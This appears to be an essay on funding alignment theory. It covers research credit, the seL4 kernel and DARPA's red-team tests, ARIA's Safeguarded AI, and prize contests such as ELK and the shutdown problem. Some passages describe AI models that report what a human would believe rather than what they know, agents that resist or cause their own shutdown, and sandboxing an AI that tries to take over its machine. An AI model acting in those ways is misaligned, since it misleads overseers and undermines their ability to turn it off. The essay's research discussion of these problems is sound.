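Alignment nonprofits and their donors are more likely than universities to read posts on alignment theory, so a good post can lead to a job or a grant. But if only a few employers and donors give credit for such posts, a researcher who loses their support has few other sources of work or funding.

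The field now has some academic jobs. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* invited applications for two-year postdoctoral fellowships in mathematics for AI safety, run jointly with the nonprofit Principles of Intelligence. The institute's name should help on a CV. After two years, though, the fellows will compete for jobs with mathematicians who spent that time publishing on conventional topics.

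### An institute that does not want credit

Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) that September. He co-founded it and is its scientific director. Hemmadi reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026) that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI developers. Its first full semester begins in January 2027.

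MAISI will hold seminars and guest lectures like a university department, but it will skip peer review and publish lecture notes or blog posts when it needs to move quickly. "We really aren't interested in credit at all," Tsimerman said in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. He added that MAISI would be thrilled if somebody else solved the problem before the institute opened.

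This attitude could fix several faults of the priority system. People who would be happy to lose a race have no reason to hide a half-finished proof. They can also work on an unfashionable problem, or publish a dead end so that others avoid it. MAISI is already cooperating with another group that might have been a competitor. SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, lists a winter school on neural networks that Tsimerman is organising with his colleague Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center.

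Wanting to prevent a disaster can make people work hard and share what they find, but it doesn't help an employer with hundreds of sincere applicants identify those who are good at mathematics. Tsimerman doesn't need credit to show his ability, because he has a Fields Medal. Hemmadi also reports that Tsimerman took leave from the University of Toronto, whereas Murfet gave up tenure. Most of the professors who visit MAISI for a semester will have jobs to return to. But a postdoc with a two-year contract who spent a semester on uncredited lecture notes would lose about a fifth of the time they have to earn their next job.

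RESI makes this distinction explicitly. Its founders, who include the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, also value sharing over being first to publish, but they promise to support junior researchers' credit and careers. MAISI could do the same with little effort by recording who proved what and later turning the best lecture notes into journal articles. A recommendation from a Fields medallist might be worth several papers, but only people who had worked closely with him could get one.

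Senior researchers who ignore credit and put their best results on a blog could also make it harder for younger researchers to earn credit. Hiring committees have little reason yet to respect the Alignment Journal. If Tsimerman, who is on its advisory board, and the visiting professors published their best results there instead, their reputations would make an article in the journal more valuable to every younger author.

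Bypassing peer review also removes a check for mistakes, and an author's reputation can't replace it. In 1991 Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields Medal, and Mikhail Kapranov published a false theorem. Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that it could not be true, but Voevodsky accepted this only in 2013. Ordinary publication had not caught the mistake either, so peer review doesn't guarantee correctness. MAISI's visitors might catch more mistakes by checking one another's proofs closely, if some of them are willing to spend their semester on it.

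### Two papers a month

Researchers need a public date to claim priority, and mathematicians and computer scientists often get theirs from arXiv. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limits a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. AI tools had helped double submissions in two years, to 40,363 in September, and those submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

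A researcher with three results ready on 2 October could post two, but would have to wait until November to post the third as a new paper, and a rival might publish it first. The limit applies to whoever submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to take turns. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month, compared with two for someone working alone. Avasthi (2026) objected that businesses producing worthless papers can rotate submitters too, so much of the burden will fall on honest authors.

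The limit itself will rarely stop a theorist, since few people finish three papers in a month without a lot of help from AI. Other rules matter more for unusual work from outside universities:

- A rejected paper uses up one of the month's two places, which makes it riskier to submit something unfamiliar, such as a new definition of an agent.
- Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, as Gault (2026) reported. An academic email address used to be enough. Independent researchers may know fewer people who can endorse them.
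- Position papers in computer science must now pass peer review before arXiv will take them, according to Avasthi. A conceptual essay on alignment could fall under this rule, so its author would need to find referees first.

A theorist can establish the date of a result in other ways. One is to add it to a paper already on arXiv, which dates every version and limits how often a paper can be revised only after its fifth revision. Another is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the proof, much as Galileo published anagrams of his discoveries. This short code can later show that the proof existed without revealing what it says, but nobody could build on the proof until its author released it.

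A forum post is also dated, and people can read it immediately, while arXiv's backlog can delay good papers for days or weeks. The date proves who was first, but the post earns the recognition Merton described only if other scientists accept a forum as a place to publish.

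## What did public money buy in formal verification?

Anyone who can't follow a proof in agent foundations has to trust its author or referees. Formal verification largely avoids this problem, because a computer checks the proof and hackers can then try to break into the finished system. Governments have also paid for much of the best-known work, so the record of what their money bought is fairly clear. The main example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that a team in Sydney proved correct in 2009.

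### What the team proved

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It decides which program runs next, which memory each program can use, and which programs can send each other messages. It has full control of the hardware, so nothing protects the rest of the computer from its mistakes. A microkernel such as seL4 reduces this risk by leaving everything it can, such as file storage, to ordinary programs. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, while Linux has tens of millions.

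The team wrote a specification of what the kernel should do with every possible request. For example, if one program asks to send a message to another, the kernel should deliver the message if the sender has permission and refuse otherwise. The kernel's code, written in C, does this by changing many numbers in memory. The team proved that if the code and the specification start in matching states, they still match after any request. By induction, they match after any series of requests, even from a malicious program. It follows that the kernel will never crash, as *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains.

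That conclusion depends on several assumptions. In 2009 the team had to assume that the compiler translated the C code into processor instructions without error. By 2014 the team had checked the translated program as well, but it still assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and a few other low-level parts worked correctly.

The proofs did not cover timing either. A program can sometimes work out another program's secrets by measuring how long operations take, as the Spectre attacks showed in 2018. Gernot Heiser, who founded the team, acknowledged in his blog post *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021) that neither seL4 nor any other operating system could yet rule out such leaks.

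A specification can also contain mistakes. To reduce this risk, the team proved that the specification had properties that are easier to understand, such as that no program can change data without permission. That proof took about seven person-months, roughly a tenth of what the team thought a direct proof from the C code would have taken.

The table shows how much work each part took, according to Klein and colleagues.

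| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Developing general tools and methods for proofs | 9 |
| Writing the specifications and proving the code correct | 11.5 |
| Proving security properties | 4.1 |
| Checking the compiled program | 2 |

By 2014 the proofs and specifications totaled 480,000 lines, about 48 for every line of code. Klein and colleagues put the cost of writing the kernel and proving the code correct at $362 per line of code, about $3 million in all. They estimated that a team verifying a new kernel with the same methods would spend $127 per line. A common rule of thumb for software certified to a lower standard was $1,000 per line.

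Students and developers had found 16 defects in the C code through ordinary use before the team began verifying it, and the team found another 144 during verification. Most were simple errors, such as typos and misreadings of the specification, but many of the mistakes the team found during the project could have crashed the kernel or let in an attacker.

Keeping the proof up to date can take a lot of work. One change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke properties that proofs about other parts of the kernel relied on.

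### Who paid, and who stopped

The team worked at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, and at the University of New South Wales. Its first commercial success was an earlier kernel that had no such proof. Open Kernel Labs, a company founded in 2006, sold that kernel, which ended up on billions of Qualcomm chips and Apple devices.

The American defence contractor General Dynamics bought Open Kernel Labs in 2012 and closed its Sydney engineering office in 2014. microkerneldude's *RIP Open Kernel Labs, Welcome Cog Systems* (2014) reports that the core engineers, most of them Heiser's former students, then founded a new company. By then General Dynamics also owned the seL4 kernel. That year, it and NICTA released seL4 as open source, microkerneldude notes, so anyone could use it for free.

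NICTA became part of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, in 2015. In May 2021 CSIRO disbanded the team behind seL4. A spokesperson told iTnews that formal methods were a mature technology with good support elsewhere (*Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*). Less than two weeks earlier, CSIRO had announced A$100 million for five fields, including AI.

CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, gave the Australian Senate another reason the following month. He said it was hard to see how Australia could build an industry on seL4 or derive a national benefit from it, because it was open source. He also regretted that the technology had gone into two billion mobile devices without earning continuing royalties. *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021), a post on Heiser's blog microkerneldude, pointed out that those devices used the earlier kernel. Heiser was defending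 his own group, but he was right about this. Marshall's error matters because the earlier kernel was a commercial product, while seL4 was research that others could build on.

Marshall's argument resembles Nelson's explanation of why companies underfund science, applied to a whole country. Much of the benefit of the American energy grants that Myers and Lanahan studied went abroad, and the share is probably higher for a country with a much smaller technology industry. Open-source kernels are therefore good candidates for joint funding by several countries.

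CSIRO was partly right that seL4 had support elsewhere. The team had helped set up the seL4 Foundation in April 2020 (CSIRO, *seL4 developers create open source foundation*). After CSIRO withdrew, new members increased the foundation's budget tenfold, according to microkerneldude's *Where is seL4 Heading?* (2021). UNSW also supported the team for six months while it looked for other money.

The decision still did some damage. The team shrank from 38 people in 2020 to 26 in January 2021 and 22 in January 2022. Heiser (2022), in *The seL4 Report*, counted 13 people who had stayed and 9 newcomers. Of those who had left, 10 still worked in the seL4 community and 10 did not. CSIRO also returned money that the US Air Force had given for research on timing leaks. Heiser listed other unsolved problems that nobody was funding.

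Other public bodies provided some of the money for new proofs. The Australian Research Council helped pay for proofs on a newer type of processor. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre began funding the team in 2022. According to the team's website, Trustworthy Systems, the funded work included chips with several processors. Companies had good reason to support a kernel they already used, but the hardest remaining research still depended partly on governments.

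### Attacking the helicopter

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the most dramatic test of seL4. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, set out to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. The seL4 kernel and CompCert, a verified compiler from the French public research institute INRIA, gave DARPA some confidence that this was possible, according to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017).

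The programme had three phases of 18 months each. One team worked on a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. NICTA supplied operating systems, and the software company Galois developed programming languages that prevent common errors. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built tools for checking the design as a whole, and Boeing applied the results to its helicopter.

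DARPA also hired professional hackers, known as a red team, to attack the vehicles. The team had six weeks for each round and full access to the source code, but was not allowed to tamper with the hardware.

- Before the researchers changed anything, the red team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. It took control of the quadcopter in flight.
- After the first phase, the red team could not break into the quadcopter. The researchers had replaced most of its software and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message without valid credentials.
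- In the second phase, seL4 divided the computer that directed each aircraft's mission into two compartments. One held security-critical software, and the other ran Linux and a camera program. The red team received full control of the Linux compartment, destroyed the camera program, and could not get out.

Later the hackers attacked the Little Bird in flight with two test pilots on board. They failed again, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

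These tests don't show how much of the improvement came from formal proofs. The researchers changed many things at once, and even unverified software that checked credentials would have been safer than the quadcopter's original software. The quadcopter did not use seL4 in the first phase. The second phase is better evidence for the kernel, because the red team already controlled part of the computer and seL4 confined it to that part. But six weeks of failed attacks can't rule out an attack that nobody thought of, or one that exploits a fault in the hardware.

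### Who uses the results

DARPA reports that it later applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Fisher notes that the programme's success also led Congress to tell the Defense Department to study such methods. DARPA followed HACMS with CASE, which aimed to apply the approach to larger systems, and later with PROVERS, which aims to make formal proofs practical for ordinary software engineers.

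By 2021 the Australian Army was using secure communication devices built on seL4, according to Heiser. The Chinese electric-car makers NIO and Li Auto were developing operating systems based on seL4. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was working with defence companies to deploy seL4 when it began funding the team in 2022.

The project has an impressive list of users for something that cost $3 million, but most of them work in defence or vehicle manufacturing, where a software failure can kill people. Fisher and colleagues thought that full proofs would probably remain too expensive for products such as online entertainment unless regulators, courts or insurers required them. Software companies have traditionally not had to pay for the damage their mistakes cause.

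Companies do pay for cheaper kinds of verification. Facebook, for example, built INFER, a tool that looks for a few common errors, such as attempts to use data that isn't there. It can check a change to the company's phone apps in less than ten minutes. Facebook benefits as soon as the tool catches a bug, without having to prove everything about the app.

### Would industry have paid for seL4?

A large technology company could easily have afforded $3 million. A bigger obstacle was that nobody knew whether the project would work. Researchers had been trying to verify operating systems since the 1970s. One early team at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent five person-years and completed only a fifth of the proofs about its code. Researchers on a later project, Verisoft XT, tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V but gave up.

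A company that gave such a project a one-in-ten chance of success in 2005 would have expected to spend about $30 million for each success. A competitor could then have used the published methods to verify a kernel of the same size for about $1.1 million, based on Klein and colleagues' estimate of $127 per line. Unless customers would have paid the first company a great deal more, it would have done better to wait.

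Customers for kernels didn't seem likely to pay that much. In October 2009, just after the proof, Heiser presented a study of possible markets to board members, apparently those of Open Kernel Labs. He saw little added value in the mobile phone market, easy entry for competitors and very low margins, according to microkerneldude. The study covered software for running several operating systems on one device, not the verified kernel, but the two would have had many of the same customers.

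Industry therefore probably would not have paid for the first proof, though a defence company might have paid for a later one. This matches Nelson's argument well, since public money paid for the uncertain part and companies got involved after it had worked.

### Proofs, tools or people?

The tools greatly reduced the effort needed for further work. Klein and colleagues estimated that building and verifying a second kernel would take 8 person-years, compared with 22.7 for seL4. The difference comes from reusing the tools and from knowing what to do.

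Few people held that knowledge. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 study that estimated there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. In *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)*, June Andronick, who led the Sydney team at CSIRO, attributed seL4's successful use partly to close cooperation between researchers and engineers from several disciplines. Many of the kernel's creators now work at UNSW or at Proofcraft, a company that grew out of the team. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is funding the next attempt to extend these methods.

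The proof was probably most valuable as a demonstration. It helped persuade DARPA to begin a much larger programme, which better tools without a finished kernel might not have done. But the proof depended on those tools, and it would gradually have gone out of date if nobody had been left who could update it. Funding only the final theorem would have missed much of the value, and so would funding training without a project large enough to test what people had learned.

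### A specification for an AI system

A correct compiler is easy to describe because the translated program must do only what the original allows, but Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can describe a correct microkernel concisely. The main specification of the seL4 microkernel took 4,900 lines in 2009. This weakens one reason sometimes given for thinking that a kernel is easier to verify than an AI system, which is that a kernel has a short specification.

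People could write the kernel's specification because it describes things inside a computer, such as memory and messages, and the kernel's designers had decided what each of them should do. But a specification for an AI system that acts as intended would have to describe the outside world and what people want from it.

Suppose a company wants to prove that an AI assistant will never reveal confidential information by email. A specification could forbid it to send certain documents. But the assistant might tell a supplier that the finance director is in Zurich this week, and the supplier might guess that the company is about to buy a Swiss rival. To rule that out, the specification would have to define what any reader could infer from any sentence. If it banned all mention of where people were, the assistant couldn't arrange a meeting.

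AI systems are also harder to verify, even once a specification exists. The Sydney team designed seL4 to be verified, and Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify existing software. A trained neural network is harder still to verify, because nobody designed its inner workings.

Researchers could avoid both problems by verifying the software that confines an AI system instead of the system itself. An AI system could take the place of the Linux compartment in the helicopter, and seL4 could prevent it from reaching anything outside without permission. Nobody would need to define good intentions or understand the neural network. This would help against an AI system that tried to take over the computer it ran on, but it wouldn't stop an email assistant from sending a harmful email, because the assistant needs permission to send email.

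### Safeguarded AI

ARIA has tried a more ambitious approach with its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as electricity grids under mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

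The gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the AI will act, and a specification of what counts as safe. The AI then proposes a way of controlling the system, with a proof that this method meets the specification. A proof checker confirms the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI.

For example, suppose an AI system controls a water tank that overflows at 10 metres. In the model, rain raises the water by at most 0.2 metres a minute, and an open drain lowers it by 0.5 metres a minute. Each minute, the AI's controller checks the level and opens the drain if the water is above 9 metres. If the level is 9 metres or less, it can be at most 9.2 a minute later. If it is between 9 and 9.2, the drain is open and the level falls by at least 0.3. A tank that starts at 9.2 metres or below therefore never rises above 9.2, whatever the pattern of rain.

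If a storm raises the water by 0.6 metres a minute, the drain can't keep up and the tank overflows. The proof is valid, but it relies on a wrong model of the weather.

The most serious criticism of proof-based safety is that the proofs are about a model of the world, and the model may be wrong. People fear advanced AI mainly because of what it might do in complicated situations, such as designing a new virus or manipulating an election, and nobody has a reliable mathematical model of human bodies or voters. Andrew Dickson made a version of this argument on LessWrong in 2024. Better tools for writing proofs don't solve this problem because they don't improve the model.

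Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be accurate if it is cautious. It could allow for rain of up to 1 metre a minute, and the AI would then have to ask for a bigger drain. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann wants models that can represent cases where nobody knows the odds. The plan also proposes monitors that check whether the world behaves as the model allows. If the water rose while the drain was open, a monitor could detect this and switch to a simple backup controller that closed the inlet.

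The reply works well for a water tank or an electricity grid, where engineers understand the system and can usually find a safe fallback. It works less well for an AI system that gives advice, because somebody might act on harmful advice before a monitor detected it. A model that allowed for every possible effect of an email would probably prevent the assistant from sending any.

### Three changes of plan

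ARIA has changed the programme considerably since 2024. It had planned to give £18 million to a nonprofit to develop AI systems that could use the programme's tools. In November 2025 it cancelled this part because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably learn to use the tools anyway. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the money to developing the tools.

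ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems to concentrate on cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the May 2026 plan, ARIA also gave up on building an international consensus around gatekeepers in time, and aims instead to make society more resilient to AI. It now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a central red team will attack the software, according to the funding page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

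Stopping early was a sensible use of public money. ARIA had paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on detailed proposals before it committed the £18 million, so it lost little by stopping. Economists would call the chance to stop at that point a real option. An agency whose budget a parliament had approved line by line would find it harder to change its plans.

But the programme has also moved away from alignment. Verified firewalls and other security software would be valuable, especially as AI makes hacking easier, and they make good early projects partly because engineers can write their specifications. Building them doesn't settle what a specification for an AI system's own behaviour should contain. Ammann expects this question to matter more as AI takes over finding proofs, because people will then have to put most of their trust in the specifications. The programme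 does fund some research on how people with different preferences could agree on what risks to accept.

Public money has also paid for more abstract theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on the mathematics of probability, specification languages, and Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic approach to AI safety, which belongs to agent foundations. Kosoy's project has closed, but it shows that a programme with a practical goal can support theory that most private donors had stopped funding.

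Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027. Its tools are open source by default, and Ammann lists their maintenance after that date as an unsolved problem. The seL4 team had a foundation a year before its main funder withdrew, so ARIA would need to set one up by the end of 2026 to give its own tools the same lead time.

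## Do prizes or grants buy more alignment theory?

DARPA paid the teams behind the hack-resistant helicopter while they worked, before anyone knew whether they would succeed. It has also offered prizes, which pay only for success. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert. The best entry covered about 7 miles, so DARPA kept the money. The next year it offered $2 million for a similar course. Five vehicles finished, and a team from Stanford University won.

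The desert race offered an inducement prize, a reward that a funder announces in advance for solving a stated problem. A grant pays people to work on a problem whether or not they solve it. Alignment theorists have received both, but far more money from grants.

### Who knows what

In 1983 the economist Brian Wright compared patents, prizes and research contracts, and showed that the best choice depends on what the funder and the researchers each know. Suppose trying to solve a problem takes $50,000 worth of a researcher's time. One researcher has a good idea and a 50% chance of solving it, and another has a 5% chance. Each knows their own chances, but the funder can't tell which researcher has the better chance.

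If the funder gives a grant to one of them at random, it has a 27.5% chance of getting a solution, so it pays about $182,000 per solution on average. If it offers a prize of $110,000 instead, the first researcher can expect $55,000 and enters, while the second can expect $5,500 and stays away. The funder then pays $110,000 per solution, because it owes nothing if the researcher fails.

The prize loses this advantage if the first researcher can't afford a 50% chance of losing $50,000. It also fails to sort the candidates if they don't know their own chances, which is common in basic research. And if many people have good ideas, several may pay for the same work even though only one can win.

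A prize also needs a clear criterion for winning. In a 2010 review of ways to reward innovation, Michael Kremer and Heidi Williams discussed how hard it can be to specify the desired result in advance. Entrants must also trust the sponsor, who has less reason to be generous after seeing the answer.

Grants avoid most of these problems. The researcher needs no savings, and nobody has to describe the answer beforehand. But the funder has to choose the right people, and it pays them even if they make bad choices or work slowly.

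### Ploughs and biologists

In a 2012 paper, Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied the prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered at its annual farm machinery competitions from 1839 to 1939. The society often chose which kinds of machine to reward by a fixed rotation, so the prizes did not simply follow whichever technology was already improving.

Brunt and colleagues found that prizes attracted many more entries and improved the quality of patents in the same fields. The extra invention did not come only from inventors switching from other work. Medals mattered more than cash, perhaps because a manufacturer could show a medal to customers. But the society's judges could test a plough in a field, an advantage that many sponsors of theory lack.

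The best-known evidence for long, flexible grants comes from biology. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on ordinary government grants. HHMI appointed people for five years, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. The government grants were shorter and paid for specific projects.

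The comparison suggests that HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more flops, which the study defined as papers cited less than any they had written before their appointment. We would expect more hits and more flops from people who take bigger risks. But HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its support also brought prestige and generous resources, so tolerance of failure may not explain the whole difference.

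### Prizes for eliciting latent knowledge

Early alignment contests were small. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *From Announcement*, reported more than 40 entries to the first round of their AI Alignment Prize, which closed at the end of 2017. They were pleased enough to raise the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000, which they divided among six winners. A commenter on *Announcement*, the post that named the fourth round's winners, wrote that entries had fallen by about 30 by then, and suspected that newcomers had given up because the winning entries looked too polished to compete with.

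The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that Christiano founded, ran a larger contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK means getting an AI model to report information it holds internally. In ARC's standard example, an AI model predicts what a security camera will show in a room with a diamond. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the model may hold the information that the diamond is gone even though the video looks normal.

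Developers could train a "reporter" to answer questions by reading the model's internal state. But they can check the answers only in cases that people understand, where two very different reporters would do equally well. One answers from the information in the model's internal state, and the other gives the answers that a person watching the video would believe. The problem is to find a training method that reliably produces the honest reporter.

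The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any method that survived all the counterexamples ARC had listed, and up to $50,000 for a promising new idea. Entrants could win without solving the whole problem. ARC made the final decision and acknowledged that its rules were not fully precise.

One of the winners, Sam Marks, suggested using continuity. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thief raises a screen with a fake picture in front of the camera, faster each time. In the ninth theft the camera just catches the screen going up, and in the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The two thefts are almost identical, so an honest reporter says both times that the diamond has gone, but a reporter that imitates a human viewer changes its answer. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the model's internal state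 changes only a little.

ARC replied with a counterexample in which the model stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" would barely change the internal state but would reverse the meaning, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answer suddenly. The penalty could then favour the wrong reporter.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. *ELK prize results* described a counterexample to each main family of proposals and reported that ARC had already considered most of the approaches. ARC acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

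The contest failed to buy a solution, but it did better at finding people, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had named as a major purpose. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $10,000 for a proposal by Jacob Hilton and $5,000 for another he wrote with Holly Mandel. Hilton later joined ARC and helped to organise its next big contest. Marks went on to do alignment research at Anthropic. ARC also gave $11,000 for four proposals made before the contest began, including $5,000 to David Dalrymple, who later ran ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. These people might well have entered the field anyway, but $274,000 is a modest price for seeing the ideas of so many potential researchers.

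### Prizes for the shutdown problem

A contest called AI Alignment Awards opened in November 2022 for work on two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem, how to design a capable AI agent that lets people turn it off. Anyone could enter with a short essay, and a clearer definition of the shutdown problem could count as a contribution. The organisers offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry but expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000.

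The contests received 118 entries. They awarded seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $66,000. Open Philanthropy had recommended a $75,000 grant to support the shutdown contest, so in this case a grant paid for prizes.

The largest prize went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proved that, under certain conditions, a more useful agent will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown in more situations. He then chose to drop one of these conditions, completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or regards them as exactly equal.

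Suppose an agent collects coins until someone shuts it down. It prefers six coins to five if both options end at noon. But it has no preference between five coins with shutdown at noon and ten coins with shutdown at one o'clock, and raising the ten to eleven doesn't change that. Such an agent has no reason to give up even one coin to delay its shutdown. Work on the idea continued after the contest. Thornley published the argument in a philosophy journal, and he and several colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to choose in roughly this way. Nobody knows whether it would work for a very capable system.

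Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that no agent can follow both of these rules without going round in circles:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, prefer the one with the higher expected score.
- If one action scores higher than another when the agent is shut down, and also when it isn't, prefer that action, whatever the chances of shutdown.

The following invented numbers show the problem.

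| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The agent prefers A to B and C to D under the rule about expected scores. Under the other rule, it prefers B to C, because 1 is greater than 0 and 11 is greater than 10, and D to A for the same reason. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A.

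Anyone can check this in a minute, but it is much harder to judge whether the two rules are the right way to describe an agent that is useful and indifferent to shutdown. According to AI Alignment Awards, Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the judges, expected the result to be useful for analysing proposed solutions.

Another $6,000 went to a team whose paper showed how to use language models to write tests for other models. Anthropic had published the paper in December 2022, about a month after the contest opened. A project of that size must have started earlier, so the prize rewarded good research without causing it. (One team member, Ethan Perez, had advised the contest and took no money.)

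### Who should judge?

The choice of judges caused an argument as soon as AI Alignment Awards opened. One commenter counted only one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference across all four judges. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another alignment prize, worried that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small community would look suspicious to established researchers. The organisers replied that the judges were among the few people who had thought hard about these problems. The organisers would have preferred precise criteria, but thought the core problems were too poorly defined.

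One commenter, who had written several mathematical papers on the shutdown problem, disagreed more deeply. The commenter considered the technical side of the problem mostly solved and thought a 2015 paper had started a myth that the problem was extremely hard. Soares was the lead author of that paper, and the contest was based on it. When specialists disagree about whether a problem is still open, a prize for solving it may go to whoever shares the judges' view of what a solution would look like.

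Grant committees can have the same bias, but a rejected applicant loses only the time spent applying, while a losing contest entrant may have done the whole project.

### A contest with an automatic score

ARC tried a very different kind of contest in 2026. Entrants had to write a program that estimates the average output of a neural network with random weights, using limited computation. ARC wants methods that work out the answer from the network's weights, rather than the obvious method of sampling, which averages the network's outputs on many random inputs.

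Suppose a single neuron receives a random number from a standard bell curve, passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its average output can be calculated exactly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an average of 100 random trials would typically miss by about 0.06. The contest's networks had many layers of interacting neurons, and small errors in an estimate accumulated from one layer to the next.

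The long-term purpose is to estimate the chance of behaviour that testers may never see. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion runs, a million tests will probably miss it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate this chance from the model's structure and then train the model to reduce it. Random networks are an easier place to start.

A computer could grade the entries. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, multiplied each estimate's squared error by the share of the computing budget the program used, counting any share below one half as one half. It planned to run each program on new networks for the final ranking, so nobody could win by fitting the public examples. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) put the prize fund at more than $150,000 over two phases. The main prizes included $120,000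 for the best scores and $30,000 for the algorithms that ARC found most enlightening.

The automatic score avoided fuzzy judging but measured only part of what ARC wanted. ARC expected the best methods to avoid sampling, but the leaders in Phase 1 mostly used variations of sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), ARC chose wider networks with fewer layers for Phase 2, which made its preferred methods more competitive. AIcrowd also banned any calculation outside its own counting software, which Phase 1 had allowed with a penalty.

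The score prizes also gave entrants a reason to keep their methods secret. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of published methods, concluded that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". One entrant found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had scored better than their own, nearly all without a public explanation. The leading teams had published nothing. A team that explained its method in August would have helped its rivals compete for the larger prizes in Phase 2.

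People who did publish contributed some useful findings. One was that multiplying a standard method's answers by about 0.992 cut its squared error to roughly a third. Two teams independently built the same set of 66,048 test directions, an example of the duplicated work that prizes can cause.

The Alignment Research Center's discretionary prizes were meant to reveal the ideas behind the programs. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favoured new methods that improved understanding, and gave less weight to carefully tuned constants and AI-written code that nobody could decipher. A written explanation greatly improved an entrant's chances. The prizes again relied on human judgement, but the judges had an easier job than in 2022 because they could start with programs that already scored well and ask why they worked.

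### Sixty grants

The Alignment Project is the broadest recent attempt to buy alignment research with grants. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grants totalled £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the total.

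The grants paid for many kinds of research, including some theory. One team includes the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information affect people's choices and will apply the same mathematics to AI systems. Another, led by the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, is testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. Researchers like these probably wouldn't spend a year on an essay contest with a top prize of $16,000.

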